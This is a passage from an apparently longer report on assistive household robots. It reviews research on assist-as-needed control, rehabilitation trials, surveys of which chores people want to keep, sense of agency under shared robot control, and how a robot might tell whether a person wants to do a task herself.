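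Engineers call this tendency slacking, though nothing in the experiment suggests that the participants decided to try less hard. Wolbrecht and colleagues link slacking to a large body of research suggesting that the human motor system keeps effort low. They also cite a study in which people with spinal cord injuries used 60% less energy walking on a treadmill when a stiff robot moved their legs than when therapists helped by hand.

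In another test, participants let the robot carry their relaxed arm for the first five movements, then started to work. With the decay, the robot reduced its support once they joined in, but without it, the robot kept carrying nearly everything. A household robot could make the same mistake if it learned on a bad morning how much help the woman needed and then gave her that much on good mornings too.

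The participants said that they "felt in control". Wolbrecht and colleagues attribute this to the robot's softness, since it gave way when someone strayed from the path. But the robot was just as soft when it carried the whole arm, so asking the woman whether she feels in control would be a poor way to find out how much of the work she is doing.

### A robot that reduces its own help

The decay turns an ordinary helping robot into an assist-as-needed robot, which gives only as much help as the movement requires. Therapists had long recommended this kind of help. A year before the arm study, *Human-robot cooperative movement training* (Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer, 2007) showed that a robot will behave this way if its objective penalizes the robot's own force.

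They considered a person who walks on a treadmill while something pushes one foot too high at each step. The push stands in for an impairment, and a robot attached to the leg can pull against it. The robot should keep the steps close to normal but use as little force as possible. Emken and colleagues wrote these two aims as a cost to minimize on the next step:

J = ½e² + ½λR²

Here the error e is how far the foot is above or below the desired height, and R is the robot's force. The weight λ (lambda) sets how heavily force is penalized relative to error, so the robot removes almost all of the error by itself when λ is tiny and hardly helps when λ is huge.

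To choose its force for the next step, the robot has to predict the next error, and for that it needs a model of the person. Emken and colleagues treated the leg as a spring with stiffness K. If I is the push from the impairment and u is the force from the person's muscles, with upward forces positive, then

e = (I + R + u) / K

The person also learns from one step to the next:

next u = p·u − g·e

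The person repeats a fraction p of her last muscle force and adds a correction of strength g to counter the last error. The fraction p, her forgetting factor, determines how much she slacks. It is less than one, so her effort fades a little with every step when there is no error to correct.

Now the best robot force can be worked out. One more unit of force changes the next error by 1/K, so the cost stops falling when e/K + λR = 0. The best force is therefore R = −e/(λK), which means that the robot should push against the error it expects, in proportion to its size. The robot cannot observe that error in advance, but it can calculate it. From the last error and its own last force, it works out how hard the person's muscles pushed, and the learning rule then predicts how hard they will push next. If the impairment stays constant, substituting this prediction gives

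next R = [p·R − (pK − g)·e − (1 − p)·I] / (1 + λK²)

The first term carries over part of the robot's last force, and the second corrects the last error. The third directly opposes the impairment and is small when p is close to one. Emken and colleagues could include it because they controlled the impairment. A clinic would have to start the robot off some other way.

The robot thus has its own forgetting factor, p/(1 + λK²). If the robot's force were not penalized, λ would be zero and the robot would keep the same fraction of its force at each step as the person keeps of hers. With any penalty, the robot keeps less. In earlier experiments, people had an average p of 0.76 and an average K of 3.0 newtons per centimeter, and Emken and colleagues set λ to 0.1. The divisor is then 1.9 and the robot's forgetting factor is 0.4. If we ignore the other terms, after five steps without errors the person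 would still be using about a quarter of her original force and the robot about 1% of its own.

The robot reduces its help faster than the person reduces her effort because its force counts as a cost and hers doesn't, so nobody had to program it to encourage her. The breakfast planner, by contrast, counted human effort as a cost and so left the woman with nothing to do. Emken and colleagues claim only that the robot is optimal for this cost. They chose both the cost and the value of λ by judgment, and a different choice might be better for recovery.

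### The treadmill experiment

The robot was tested on ten healthy people aged 23 to 39. It both created the impairment and provided the help. As the left leg swung forward, the robot pushed it upward with a peak force of about 6% of the person's body weight.

Without help, people stepped much too high at first. They gradually learned to press down against the push, and their steps returned toward normal. When the researchers switched off the push without warning, people still pressed down, and their steps became abnormal again. This after-effect depends on what the person has learned, so it is a better test of learning than a normal-looking step, which the robot may have produced.

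With the robot's help, the first errors were much smaller. The help decreased with practice but never reached zero, because its objective always allowed some robot force in exchange for a smaller error and because the robot corrected the normal variation in people's steps. So the researchers made a second version that gave little or no weight to errors within the person's usual range. The help then faded to zero for all ten people and came back briefly when a step strayed toward the edge of that range. Their after-effects did not differ significantly from those of people learning without help.

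In the third version, which four of the ten people tried, the researchers set the robot's forgetting factor to 0.90, above the human average of 0.76, so the robot would normally reduce its force more slowly than the person reduced theirs. The formula gives such a value only if λ is negative, as if the robot were rewarded for using force. As the equations predicted, the robot took over, and by the end it was cancelling 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push for the four people. When the researchers switched everything off, the after-effects were significantly smaller than after training against the full push. The four had walked with small errors but learned much less about how to do so themselves.

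The experiment had only four participants, and forgetting factors varied so much between people that 0.90 may not have been above all of theirs. The participants also failed to learn something new over a few hundred steps, whereas the woman already knows how to butter toast, so the result doesn't show that she would lose that skill. It would be reasonable, though, to worry about someone relearning a skill after a stroke.

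Emken and colleagues point out that even the version that worked may make people learn more slowly than they would without help, because the robot introduces the difficulty gradually. In earlier work, briefly exaggerating people's errors had made them learn faster. The researchers therefore recommend assistance mainly where large errors are dangerous or discouraging. A crooked smear of butter isn't dangerous, so if the aim is to keep the woman skilled and the mess doesn't discourage her, the robot may do best not to help.

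### Who did the work?

A simplified example with made-up numbers shows why results can look good even when the robot has taken over. Let the effort needed to cancel the impairment be 100%. On each step, the person and the robot each repeat a fraction of their last effort, called the forgetting factor, and add 0.2 times the remaining error. The forgetting factor is 0.95 for the person and 0.8 for the robot.

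At first neither the person nor the robot makes any effort, so the error is 100%. On the next step each supplies 20%, leaving an error of 60%. On the step after that, the person supplies 31% (0.95 × 20 plus 0.2 × 60) and the robot 28%, leaving an error of 41%. The robot's effort peaks at just over 30% and then declines, while the person's keeps rising.

The person's and the robot's efforts level off when each adds as much effort at each step as they lose. The person loses 5% of her effort and adds 20% of the error, so her effort must be four times the error. The robot loses 20% of its effort and adds 20% of the error, so its effort must equal the error. She therefore supplies four sixths of the effort needed, the robot supplies one sixth, and one sixth remains as error. If the two forgetting factors were swapped, the robot would supply four sixths and the person one sixth.

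| | Person's forgetting factor | Robot's forgetting factor | Person's effort | Robot's effort | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot forgets faster | 0.95 | 0.8 | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Person forgets faster | 0.8 | 0.95 | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| No robot | 0.95 | – | 80% | – | 20% |

The error is about the same in the first two rows, although the person does four times as much of the work in the first. The last row shows that even a robot that forgets quickly reduces the person's effort. Alone, she would have supplied 80%. With the robot, the error fell by about three percentage points and her effort fell by 13 points.

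This example uses Emken and colleagues' rule for the person, with forces written as shares of the impairment and g/K set to 0.2 (their measured averages give about 0.27). The robot's rule is simpler than theirs. It leaves out the term that directly opposes the impairment, and it gives the robot the same response to errors as the person, whereas the full formula calculates that response from the cost.

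This second simplification affects the shares. If the robot keeps its forgetting factor of 0.8 but adds 0.8 times the error instead of 0.2, it supplies as much effort as the person, 44% each, even though it forgets faster. So a designer who wants the person to do most of the work also has to keep the robot from reacting too strongly to errors. The second treadmill version did this by largely ignoring small errors.

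Measuring the robot's force or turning the robot off can show who did the work. At home, turning it off might mean keeping it out of the kitchen one morning a month, if the woman agrees, to see how she manages. Wilson and colleagues similarly propose judging a coaching robot by how much its user can do without prompts. A record that breakfast was on the table by half past seven every day would not measure her abilities.

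### Does this kind of control help people recover?

Wolbrecht and colleagues showed that the decay makes people work harder, but did not test whether it helps them recover. Other researchers have tried to find out, though many trials make the wrong comparison for this purpose. *Patient performance assessment methods for upper extremity rehabilitation in assist-as-needed therapy strategies*, a 2025 review, describes one by Peng and colleagues with 24 stroke patients. Half trained with a robot that let the arm move freely near the intended path and adjusted its help to their errors. The other half did conventional training for the same amount of time. After 20 sessions, both groups had improved on the Fugl-Meyer assessment, a standard test of movement after a stroke, the robot group somewhat more. But with 12 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, it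 may come from something else about robot training, such as the number of repetitions.

In *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery*, Choudhuri, Solomon and colleagues (2026) found 13 randomized trials in which the groups differed only in whether, how much or in what way the robot helped. Nine of these, with 272 stroke survivors, reported Fugl-Meyer scores that the reviewers could combine. On average, the group with the experimental form of help recovered 0.43 standard deviations more. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.01 to 0.86, so the true effect could be anything from nothing to large, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

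That average also combines trials that compared help with no help and trials that compared more help with less. Only two compared assist-as-needed control with a more fixed kind of help. In a 2019 trial by Cho and Song, 38 people with long-standing but mild impairment after a stroke practiced reaching for 40 minutes, three times a week, for six weeks. Those with assist-as-needed control gained four points on the 66-point Fugl-Meyer scale, and those with constant guidance gained two. In a 2017 trial by Frullo and colleagues, 14 people with spinal cord injuries did about equally well with assist-as-needed control and with fixed help that they triggered themselves. A trial that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

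Some other trials suggest that more help can be better. In one, a robot helped 30 people move their fingers, giving one group enough help to succeed about 82% of the time and the other enough to succeed about 55% of the time. Both groups improved, with no significant difference between them. If anything, the people with more help recovered more and felt more motivated, especially those with severe impairments. In another trial, with only 13 people, those who had a robot's help in every session gained more than those who had it in half the sessions. But in a third trial, 14 participants practiced reaching while a robot supported the arm's weight, and those whose support changed progressively gained more strength and speed than those who had full support throughout.

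These results do not really conflict with slacking, because someone who fails nearly half the time may also stop trying, and then she gets no practice. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that the right amount of help keeps a task challenging enough to motivate people. That amount will differ from person to person, and it may be a lot for someone who can barely move her fingers.

The review also leaves out the trials most relevant to a robot that takes over a task. Choudhuri and colleagues excluded comparisons between patients who moved actively and patients who let the robot move them, because the two groups differed in effort. This makes sense for isolating the effect of the robot's physical help. But if a robot that takes over does harm, it does so largely by reducing the person's effort, so the review can't show whether a robot that does everything slows recovery. All 13 trials also studied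 therapy that lasted only a few weeks, and none followed people whose robots did their household tasks. It is still a guess that the woman would become less able to make her own breakfast if a robot made it for a year.

### Needing practice and wanting to do it

Better trials might one day show that too much help does make people less able. A designer would then have a good reason to make the robot do less at breakfast, but the woman's reason is that she wants to do the task herself.

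Suppose her tremor comes from a disease that will get worse even if she practices. A robot whose purpose is to preserve her abilities then has no reason to leave her the knife. She may still want to make breakfast, perhaps more than before because she knows she won't always be able to. For the man who spends an hour on his shirt, doing the buttons may be good for his fingers, but he would rather be at work. An assist-as-needed robot would keep reducing its help as long as he coped. Whether anyone may withhold help for his own good is a separate moral question.

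A person can also get the practice without doing the task. A therapist might offer the woman ten minutes of daily hand exercises that help her grip as much as spreading butter does. If she cared only about staying able, she could do the exercises and let the robot make the toast. She may understand this and still refuse, because she wants to make breakfast herself.

An assist-as-needed robot would also misjudge some of what she does. It needs a target, such as the normal height of a step, and treats departures from it as errors, but there is no normal way to butter toast. If she likes it thick at one corner, the robot could push her hand toward an even layer. Even when she does make a mistake, she may prefer to fix it herself. The penalty on force also applies only within a movement that person and robot make together. A robot could avoid that penalty entirely by never touching her arm and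 still have the whole breakfast ready before she gets up, so protecting her wish to make it herself would require a penalty on doing whole tasks for her.

Wanting to do a task can still affect how well a person does it. Dickerson (1994) had young and old adults do simple cooking tasks and some meaningless tasks invented for the study, with different degrees of perceived control. Having a choice significantly affected their process skills, which are the skills people use to organize and adapt what they are doing. A robot that estimated the woman's abilities from exercises someone else had set might therefore misjudge how she would manage a breakfast she had chosen to make.

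## Which tasks do people want to keep, and what will they give up to keep them?

The woman with the tremor would rather make her own breakfast than have it six minutes sooner. A company that builds robots for thousands of kitchens needs to know how many of its customers share her preference, what else they want to do themselves, and how much time or help they would give up to do it. Researchers have often asked people what they want robots to do, but seldom what they want to keep doing themselves, so most of the evidence is indirect.

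### Cleaning first, cooking last

The largest survey comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, Li and colleagues' benchmark of 1,000 everyday activities for testing household robots in simulation. *Why Automate This?*, by Ray, Pang and colleagues, describes the survey and analyzes its results. The 1,949 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They were asked to "rate how much you want a robot to do this activity for you", from 1 to 10. Each participant rated 50 of about 2,000 tasks taken from time-use surveys and the how-to site WikiHow, so a typical task got about 49 ratings.

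People most wanted a robot for cleaning jobs, such as mopping the floor and scrubbing bathroom fixtures. Ray and colleagues then grouped the tasks into the categories of a government survey, 20 of which cover household activities. Among these 20, people most wanted a robot for cleaning outside the house, followed by cleaning up after meals and cleaning indoors. They least wanted one for preparing food and drink. Serving food ranked second to last, and organizing the household and looking after pets were also near the bottom.

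This suggests that the woman's wish to make her own breakfast is not unusual. But people can have other reasons for a low rating. Someone who gives cooking a 2 may love to cook, or she may prefer her husband's cooking, expect a robot to cook badly, or eat meals that need little cooking.

Ray and colleagues checked whether people want help with the tasks that take them longest. They used the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for a whole day's activities minute by minute, and its Well-Being Module, in which some of the same people rate three of those activities from 0 to 6 for happiness, meaningfulness, pain, sadness, stress and tiredness.

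Ray and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much time people spend on a household activity and how much they want a robot to do it. The rank correlation was 0.03, on a scale from −1 for two lists in opposite order to 1 for two lists in the same order. Of the 20 activities, preparing food and drink took the most time, and it was also the one people least wanted to hand over. A designer who tried to save people as much time as possible would therefore start with the activity they most want to keep.

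How people felt during an activity was a better predictor of whether they wanted a robot to do it. They tended to want robots for activities that made them less happy (a correlation of −0.36) or caused them more pain (0.30). Correlations for the other four feelings were weaker and could easily be due to chance. The clearest contrast is between cooking, when people are fairly happy, and cleaning up the kitchen, which ranks 18th out of 20 for happiness.

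Even happiness accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ranking (the square of the correlation). Ray and colleagues also calculated 42 of these correlations, for seven measures in the whole population and in five subgroups, and counted each as significant if it had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. With that many tests, about two would pass by chance alone. Six passed, so some of the correlations are probably real, but it is hard to be sure which.

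The people who rated tasks for BEHAVIOR-1K were also different from those who reported their time and feelings. Together, the surveys show that the activities Americans enjoy on average are also ones that, on average, they would rather not give to a robot. The surveys can't show that the people who enjoy cooking are the same people who want to keep doing it, though it would be surprising if they weren't.

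### How much people differ

Men wanted robots for laundry and sewing more than women did, and women wanted them more for repairs, gardening, and heating and cooling. Ray and colleagues found that each sex was more eager to automate the jobs it spent less time on than the other did (a correlation of −0.42). They suggest that people may want someone or something to do these jobs for them. So some of the demand for laundry robots comes from men who do little laundry. This matters for assistive robots because the person who buys or sets up the robot may not be the one who does the task. For example, a son may rate making breakfast as an ideal job for a robot even though he has never made it in his mother's kitchen.

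People's wishes also vary with what they can do. Lee, Yeung and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of assistance preferences of older adults with different functional dependence levels*, interviewed 385 people aged 65 or over, recruited in public places around Hong Kong. None had used a robot or been diagnosed with cognitive impairment. The researchers grouped them by the Katz index, which counts how many of six basic activities a person manages without help: bathing, dressing, using the toilet, moving from bed to chair, controlling bladder and bowels, and eating. The 197 independent people managed all six, the 98 partly dependent people three to five, and the 90 dependent people two at most.

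Participants imagined a robot that could do household tasks as well as a human. For each of 48 tasks, they said whether they would want help from only a human (1), preferably a human (2), either (3), preferably a robot (4) or only a robot (5). These are some of the average answers:

| Task | Independent | Partly dependent | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathing | 1.86 | 3.37 | 3.56 |
| Brushing teeth | 2.38 | 3.24 | 3.08 |
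| Getting dressed | 2.51 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Eating | 2.48 | 2.33 | 2.38 |
| Preparing meals | 2.52 | 2.78 | 2.98 |
| Washing dishes by hand | 3.17 | 3.18 | 3.40 |
| Cleaning windows | 3.69 | 3.87 | 3.80 |

The groups agreed about most chores, but not about personal care. Independent people wanted a human to help them bathe, while those who needed more help tended to prefer a robot. The difference between groups accounts for 52% of the variation in answers about bathing. Lee and colleagues speculate that the dependent people didn't have enough human help, so they preferred a robot to no help.

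The dependent group's answers fit the proposal by Felber and colleagues that robots should help with private tasks and humans should help with sociable ones. But they were thinking of people who are not used to human help with personal care. In Hong Kong, the people not used to such help were mainly the independent participants, who wanted a human for bathing more than for any other kind of personal care.

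Cooking was the only chore for which all three groups preferred a human. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the importance of proper cooking in Chinese culture, which may be part of the reason. But Americans also put food preparation last among household activities, so a more general explanation seems likely. Perhaps many people in both places care who makes their food.

People also disagreed about a single task roughly twice as much as the average answers differed from one task to another. Answers about a single task typically have a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.1 points, compared with about 0.45 points for the average answers across the 48 tasks. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because a person who has never seen a robot may give a different answer next week. Still, a designer who knows only that the task is cooking can tell rather little about what a given customer wants.

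A more basic limitation of the checklist is that it has no option for "I'd do it myself". The independent participants could all bathe without help, so they had to imagine needing a helper before choosing one. Some who chose "only a human" may have meant themselves. A woman who makes her own breakfast and wants to keep doing so could only have said which helper she would dislike less.

### Wanting control over the robot

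Some people who don't want a robot to do everything may not care much about the tasks themselves, and may only dislike a machine acting in their home when they are not in charge of it. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of control by surveying 21 people at an American university, 18 women and three men, all aged 18 to 34. Participants watched a video of Stretch, the wheeled robot with a single arm, and then read descriptions of four versions of it.

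The first version does household tasks on command and also starts some by itself when it detects a need. The second learns from the user's demonstrations and then works by itself. A hired professional steers the third from a distance, and the user steers the fourth. Participants imagined using each version and rated it from 1 to 5 on six aspects of agency, such as control, decision-making and responsibility.

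Yang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the average ratings. It starts from 3.365 for the robot that the user steers. If a robot acts by itself, the model subtracts 0.865, and if a third party programs or steers it, the model subtracts 1.996. The manufacturer counts as a third party here. If both are true, it adds back 0.980, because the two losses overlap. This gives the following predictions:

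| Robot | Acts by itself | Third party involved | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| User steers it | No | No | 3.4 |
| User teaches it | Yes | No | 2.5 |
| Manufacturer programs it | Yes | Yes | 1.5 |
| Hired operator steers it | No | Yes | 1.4 |

Participants minded a stranger's involvement about twice as much as the robot acting by itself. Once a stranger was involved, whether the robot acted by itself hardly mattered, since −0.865 and +0.980 nearly cancel out. Trust could make up for much of the loss, as the model adds 1.25 points for participants who said they trusted the third party. This raises the score of the robot with a hired operator to 2.6, about level with the robot the user teaches.

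Participants then ranked the four robots for several household situations. For watering plants and fetching the mail while the user is away, they mostly preferred a robot that works by itself. For playing a board game with a sick mother or feeding the dog, they most often chose to steer the robot themselves. For making a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine for someone recovering from surgery, they overwhelmingly wanted to steer it themselves. One participant wrote, "I only trust myself here," and the fully autonomous robot ranked last for these tasks.

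The sample was small, young and mostly female, and nobody used a robot. Yang and colleagues did not recruit disabled people, but they say researchers should work with disabled people next. The general pattern is still plausible, because most of us supervise a new babysitter more closely than a new gardener.

But this kind of control is different from doing the task. In the snack example, the parent wants the child to be safe, so she would have much less reason to steer the robot if she became certain that it would never pick up the peanut butter. The woman with the tremor already believes that her robot makes good toast and still wants to make it herself, so a better robot would not satisfy her.

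A person can also want control over a task she can't do by hand. The man in Norway who wanted the robot EVE to let go of his drink only when he said "ok" wanted this kind of control. The woman may have no interest in steering a robot arm around her kitchen, as long as it leaves the bread to her. If she taught the robot to make toast exactly as she likes it, Yang and colleagues' model predicts that she would keep a fair amount of her sense of agency, but she would no longer be making the toast herself.

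Risk is therefore a poor guide to which tasks to leave to people. If a designer read the survey and let the robot act freely whenever little could go wrong, the robot would make the toast, since that is among the safest household tasks. It would then ask her to supervise her medicines, which she might gladly hand over.

Wanting control overlaps somewhat with wanting to do a task. One participant preferred to teach the robot that would play games with her mother, because it would represent her best that way. She seems to have wanted the visit to come from her, even though she couldn't be there. This is close to wanting to do the task herself, and a perfectly reliable robot programmed at the factory would not have satisfied her.

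People also react differently to losing the same amount of control. *The Influence of Robot Autonomy on Sense of Control and Trust* (Woźniak, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with a simple game in which players told a robot character which box of points to collect, and some robots disobeyed. Players generally trusted a robot that disobeyed to get them a better result more than one that disobeyed for no benefit, but their trust was unrelated to how much control they felt they had. Their ratings of the helpful robot's cooperativeness formed two clusters with relatively few people in between, so a robot designed for the average player would have suited few of them. However, the players had only points to lose and no reason to enjoy collecting boxes.

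### Letting a robot plan the work

None of these surveys shows what people would give up to keep a task, because respondents give up nothing by ticking a box. We need studies in which people work with a robot and experience its help.

The best-known result suggests that people will give up control quite readily. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues had 24 people each assemble a Lego model in a mock factory team with a two-armed wheeled robot and a human assistant, who was one of the experimenters. The team had to fetch eight kits of parts, check them and build them. The robot could only fetch, and did so slowly.

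Each participant worked under three arrangements, in varying order. In the first, the participant assigned every job. In the second, the participant chose only their own jobs and the robot divided up the rest. In the third, the robot assigned every job. In all three, the robot worked out the order of the jobs.

On average, participants took 315 seconds to assign all the jobs and 108 seconds to choose only their own, while the robot needed 30 seconds. The assembly then took 582 seconds when the participant had assigned everything, 564 when they had shared the decision and 520 when the robot had decided. Participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it had assigned all the jobs, and least willing if they had assigned them all themselves. This surprised Gombolay and colleagues, who had expected people to like sharing the decision best. In the first version of the paper, Gombolay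 and colleagues (2014) concluded that workers would rather belong to an efficient team than have a role in scheduling that slows it down.

The robot took over only the planning, so this conclusion is not a strong reason to take over the woman's breakfast. Giving the robot full control saved 347 seconds across planning and assembly, and 285 of those came from faster planning. Participants had to assign 16 pieces of work among three team members with pen and paper, following rules about stations and deadlines. One called it "a headache". They were glad to give up the planning, and they still built Lego under every arrangement.

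The experimenters had also chosen the work and told everyone to finish it quickly. The participants were students and young professionals from around a university campus. They worked for 90 minutes, and none of their jobs depended on it. Gombolay and colleagues accept that factory workers might feel differently after years with a robot. Even in this group, one person thought there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". Another wanted to choose their own tasks because some were more fun, even if the team took slightly longer. Nobody asked how much extra time that person would accept.

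Gombolay and colleagues also found that participants who could choose their own jobs took on about 12% more work than the robot would have given them. When the experiment was repeated with a human in the robot's place, participants who chose their own jobs took on about 11% less. The extra work is therefore weak evidence that people want to do things themselves, because participants who simply enjoyed building should have taken extra work on both teams. They may instead have had a low opinion of what the robot could do. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that people tend to underestimate how long they will need and overestimate how long others will need, and that they do so more with a robot.

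### Steering the arm oneself

Studies of assistive robot arms suggest the opposite. In *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues worked with ten people who had spinal cord injuries, on average almost 17 years after the injury. Once a week for three weeks, the participants spent one to two hours using a robot arm to fetch six everyday objects from two shelves, one at countertop height and one near the floor. Without the arm or someone's help, most could not pick up any of the objects.

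The researchers randomly assigned the participants to two groups. One group steered the arm manually, with separate commands to move the gripper in each direction and to tilt or turn it. The other clicked on an object in a camera picture, and the arm fetched it automatically. Automatic control was more efficient and more consistent. People who steered manually needed more time and clicks for objects on the low shelf than on the high one, but the shelf made no difference under automatic control.

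Kim and colleagues were surprised to find that people with the automatic arm were no more satisfied than those who controlled it manually. The study's 2012 journal version, *How Autonomy Impacts Performance And Satisfaction*, is now a standard reference for the claim that disabled people want to keep control, and later researchers cite the manual group's higher average satisfaction score. But a study of ten people is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Each person used the arm in only one mode, so none could say which they preferred, and in groups this small one or two enthusiastic people can decide which average is higher.

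The questionnaire may also have favored manual control, because it measured how much a device affects a person's feelings of competence, adaptability and self-esteem. Someone who has spent three weeks learning to pick up a box with a difficult machine may well feel more competent than someone who has clicked on the box. The result is still real. That feeling of competence is close to what the woman gets from spreading jam to the edge of her toast, and measures of time or clicks don't capture it.

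In 2020, Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied how much autonomy people with mobility impairments want a feeding robot to have. According to a summary by other researchers, participants tended to prefer arrangements that took more effort but left them more in control. The robot carried the food in every arrangement, however, so participants could choose how to direct its help but not whether to eat with their own hands.

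That summary comes from Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, who measured more directly how a robot's help affects people's feeling of control. Their 24 participants, mostly students and other young adults, used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a small can of tomato paste. The robot knew where the can was and mixed its own command with theirs:

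executed command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

The person steers alone when α is 0, and the robot chooses the direction when α is 1. In either case, the arm moves only while the person pushes the joystick.

Suppose someone pushes the joystick 60 degrees away from the straight path to the can. If her command and the robot's are equally strong, the arm moves about 14 degrees away from where she pushed when α is 0.25, 30 degrees when it is 0.5, and 46 degrees when it is 0.75. If she aims straight at the can, the two commands are the same, and the arm goes where she pushed whatever the value of α.

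Each participant grasped the can with α at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, without knowing the setting, and then rated four statements, such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." When the robot helped more, the arm took a shorter path but people felt less in control. Across the 120 grasps, people tended to report a stronger sense of agency when the arm took a longer, less efficient path (correlation 0.52).

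The robot's help both shortened the path and overrode people's commands, so this correlation doesn't show that efficiency itself made people feel less in control. The overriding is the more likely reason. Collier and colleagues found that people's sense of agency was lower when the arm moved further from the direction they had pushed. People still felt in control during some nearly perfect grasps with a lot of help, perhaps because they were already aiming well. Collier and colleagues also cite studies, some on driving, in which more automation made people feel more in control.

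They propose that a robot could track this gap as a rough sign of how the user feels. That sign might be wrong for the woman with the tremor. If her hand jerks left and the robot keeps the knife straight, the gap between her movement and the knife's is large, but the knife has gone where she wanted. She might feel more in control because of the help.

Collier and colleagues then let participants set α themselves with a dial. They told participants that time didn't matter and had them pick up a water bottle and a golf ball on a tee. Participants could turn the robot's help off completely, but they did so in only about 5% of the 192 trials. In about 20% they chose nearly full help, and in a little over half they stayed close to 0.5. The dial started at 0.5 every time, so many participants may have left it there. Still, they evidently had no strong wish to do all the steering, although they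 felt more in control when they did.

People in another experiment did give up some performance. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), 17 people, four with spinal cord injuries, adjusted how a robot arm shared control with them until they were satisfied. According to Collier and colleagues, participants chose settings that did not perform best, even after trying the one that did. They may have preferred their own settings because they felt more in control, or because the arm moved more predictably.

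### Why the results conflict

Gombolay and colleagues advise designers to give robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating a team, while Collier and colleagues warn that more robot autonomy can take away people's sense of agency. Both can be right because their participants stood to lose different things.

The most plausible explanation is that people mind losing the planning less than losing the doing. A robot that assigns jobs takes over planning that most people didn't want to do, whereas one that moves the arm in a direction they didn't choose interferes with an action while they are performing it. On this view, the woman might be happy for her robot to remind her to put the kettle on before slicing the bread, but annoyed if it sliced the bread. Some people love planning, though. A man who has organized his family's Christmas dinner for thirty years might let a robot peel every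 potato as long as he decides what goes into the oven and when.

How much people want to keep a task also depends on whose project it is. Gombolay and colleagues' participants had no reason to care about the Lego model except that someone had asked them to build it quickly. People who fetch things for themselves at home have their own purposes and can take their time. But neither Kim and colleagues nor Collier and colleagues let participants choose the objects, and hardly anyone is attached to an object like a can of tomato paste. The experiments with robot arms therefore probably underestimate how much people mind losing a task they care about.

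Disability may explain part of the difference. A student who steers a robot arm for an hour can go home and pick things up by hand. For someone who has not been able to pick up a cup for 17 years, steering the arm may be the closest thing to doing it herself, so she loses more when the arm does everything. This doesn't show that disabled people generally want to do more of the work. Steering an arm with a dozen commands is tiring, and the disability-rights argument is that people should be able to spend their effort where they like. Collier and colleagues say that their findings can't simply carry over to disabled users, whose sense of agency may differ.

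Both studies were also short. Gombolay and colleagues' participants had 90 minutes with their robot, and Kim and colleagues' had at most six hours over three weeks. People's wishes could change in either direction with longer use. Someone who enjoys steering a robot arm at first may tire of it after making hundreds of cups of tea. Letting a robot assign the jobs may be restful initially, but people may come to resent it if nobody asks them for a year what they would like to do.

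The studies differ in all of these ways at once, so they can't show how much each difference contributes. To find out, researchers would have to vary one at a time, for instance by letting the same disabled participants hand over either the planning or the movement in a task they had chosen.

### The price nobody has measured

None of these studies measured what the woman would give up to handle breakfast herself. The surveys had no option for doing the task oneself. In the experiments with robot arms, the robot did the lifting in every condition, so participants chose between two ways of using a robot. Gombolay and colleagues' participants did some of the work by hand, but they had no particular wish to do it.

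None of the researchers measured how many minutes people would give up to do a task they could do and wanted to do. They also didn't measure how much help people would refuse, how much mess they would put up with, or whether any of this changes after months with a robot at home.

It would not be very hard to start measuring how much time people will give up to keep a task. Researchers could find people who say they want to make their own breakfast and give each of them a robot that can make all of it, part of it or none. Each morning, the robot would announce how long each option would take, and the researchers would vary the times. If a woman makes her own toast when it takes six extra minutes but usually hands it over when it takes twenty, the most extra time she will accept on ordinary mornings is somewhere between six and twenty minutes. If she makes it whatever the delay, she may not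 be trading it against time at all.

The study would have to run for months, because the robot's novelty would affect people's choices in the first weeks. The researchers would also need to ask people why they chose as they did, because a woman who lets the robot handle her breakfast one morning may have decided that twenty minutes is too long to spend on it, or she may have slept badly.

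## How can a robot tell that a person wants to do a task?

The woman with the tremor takes out the bread for breakfast. Her robot has to work out whether she wants to make the toast herself today. It can see her hands and hear her voice, and it has a record of her breakfasts over the past few months.

A robot can't tell from surveys whether a particular person wants to do a task, because people differ so much about any single task. It can't tell from her ability either. Most research on when a robot should step in tries to detect whether a person needs help, but needing help is different from wanting it. She may struggle with the jam lid and want to keep trying, or slice the bread easily and be glad to let the robot do it. A robot that measures only need will get both cases wrong.

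### What she says

A standing instruction, such as "I make my own breakfast," is usually the best evidence, because the person gave it when she had time to think. The robot can still misapply it. She may not have meant it to cover emptying the dishwasher to find a plate, or she may have given it before her tremor got worse and not thought about it since.

A robot's instructions may come from someone other than the person it helps. Łukasik, Tobis and colleagues (2018), in *Could Robots Help Older People with Age-Related Nutritional Problems?*, surveyed 252 people in five European countries. Of those under 65, 89.2% agreed that a robot should remind an older person of meals or drinks, compared with 67.5% of those aged 65 or over. The researchers point out that older people tended to imagine the robot in their own lives, while younger people were thinking of somebody else. If an older woman's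 son fills in the settings, the robot may follow his wishes instead of hers.

What she says at the moment is more up to date but often harder to interpret. *Developing Computational Models of Social Assistance to Guide Socially Assistive Robots* (Wilson, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that helps people sort their pills into a grid of days and times. Its software searches their speech for key words that suggest they need help. That works for "Please help me", but someone who says "I forget when my doctor's appointment is" may also want an answer. A program that searches for "help me" would also find it in "don't help me". A woman who swears at a jam lid may be asking for help or only expressing frustration.

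### What she does

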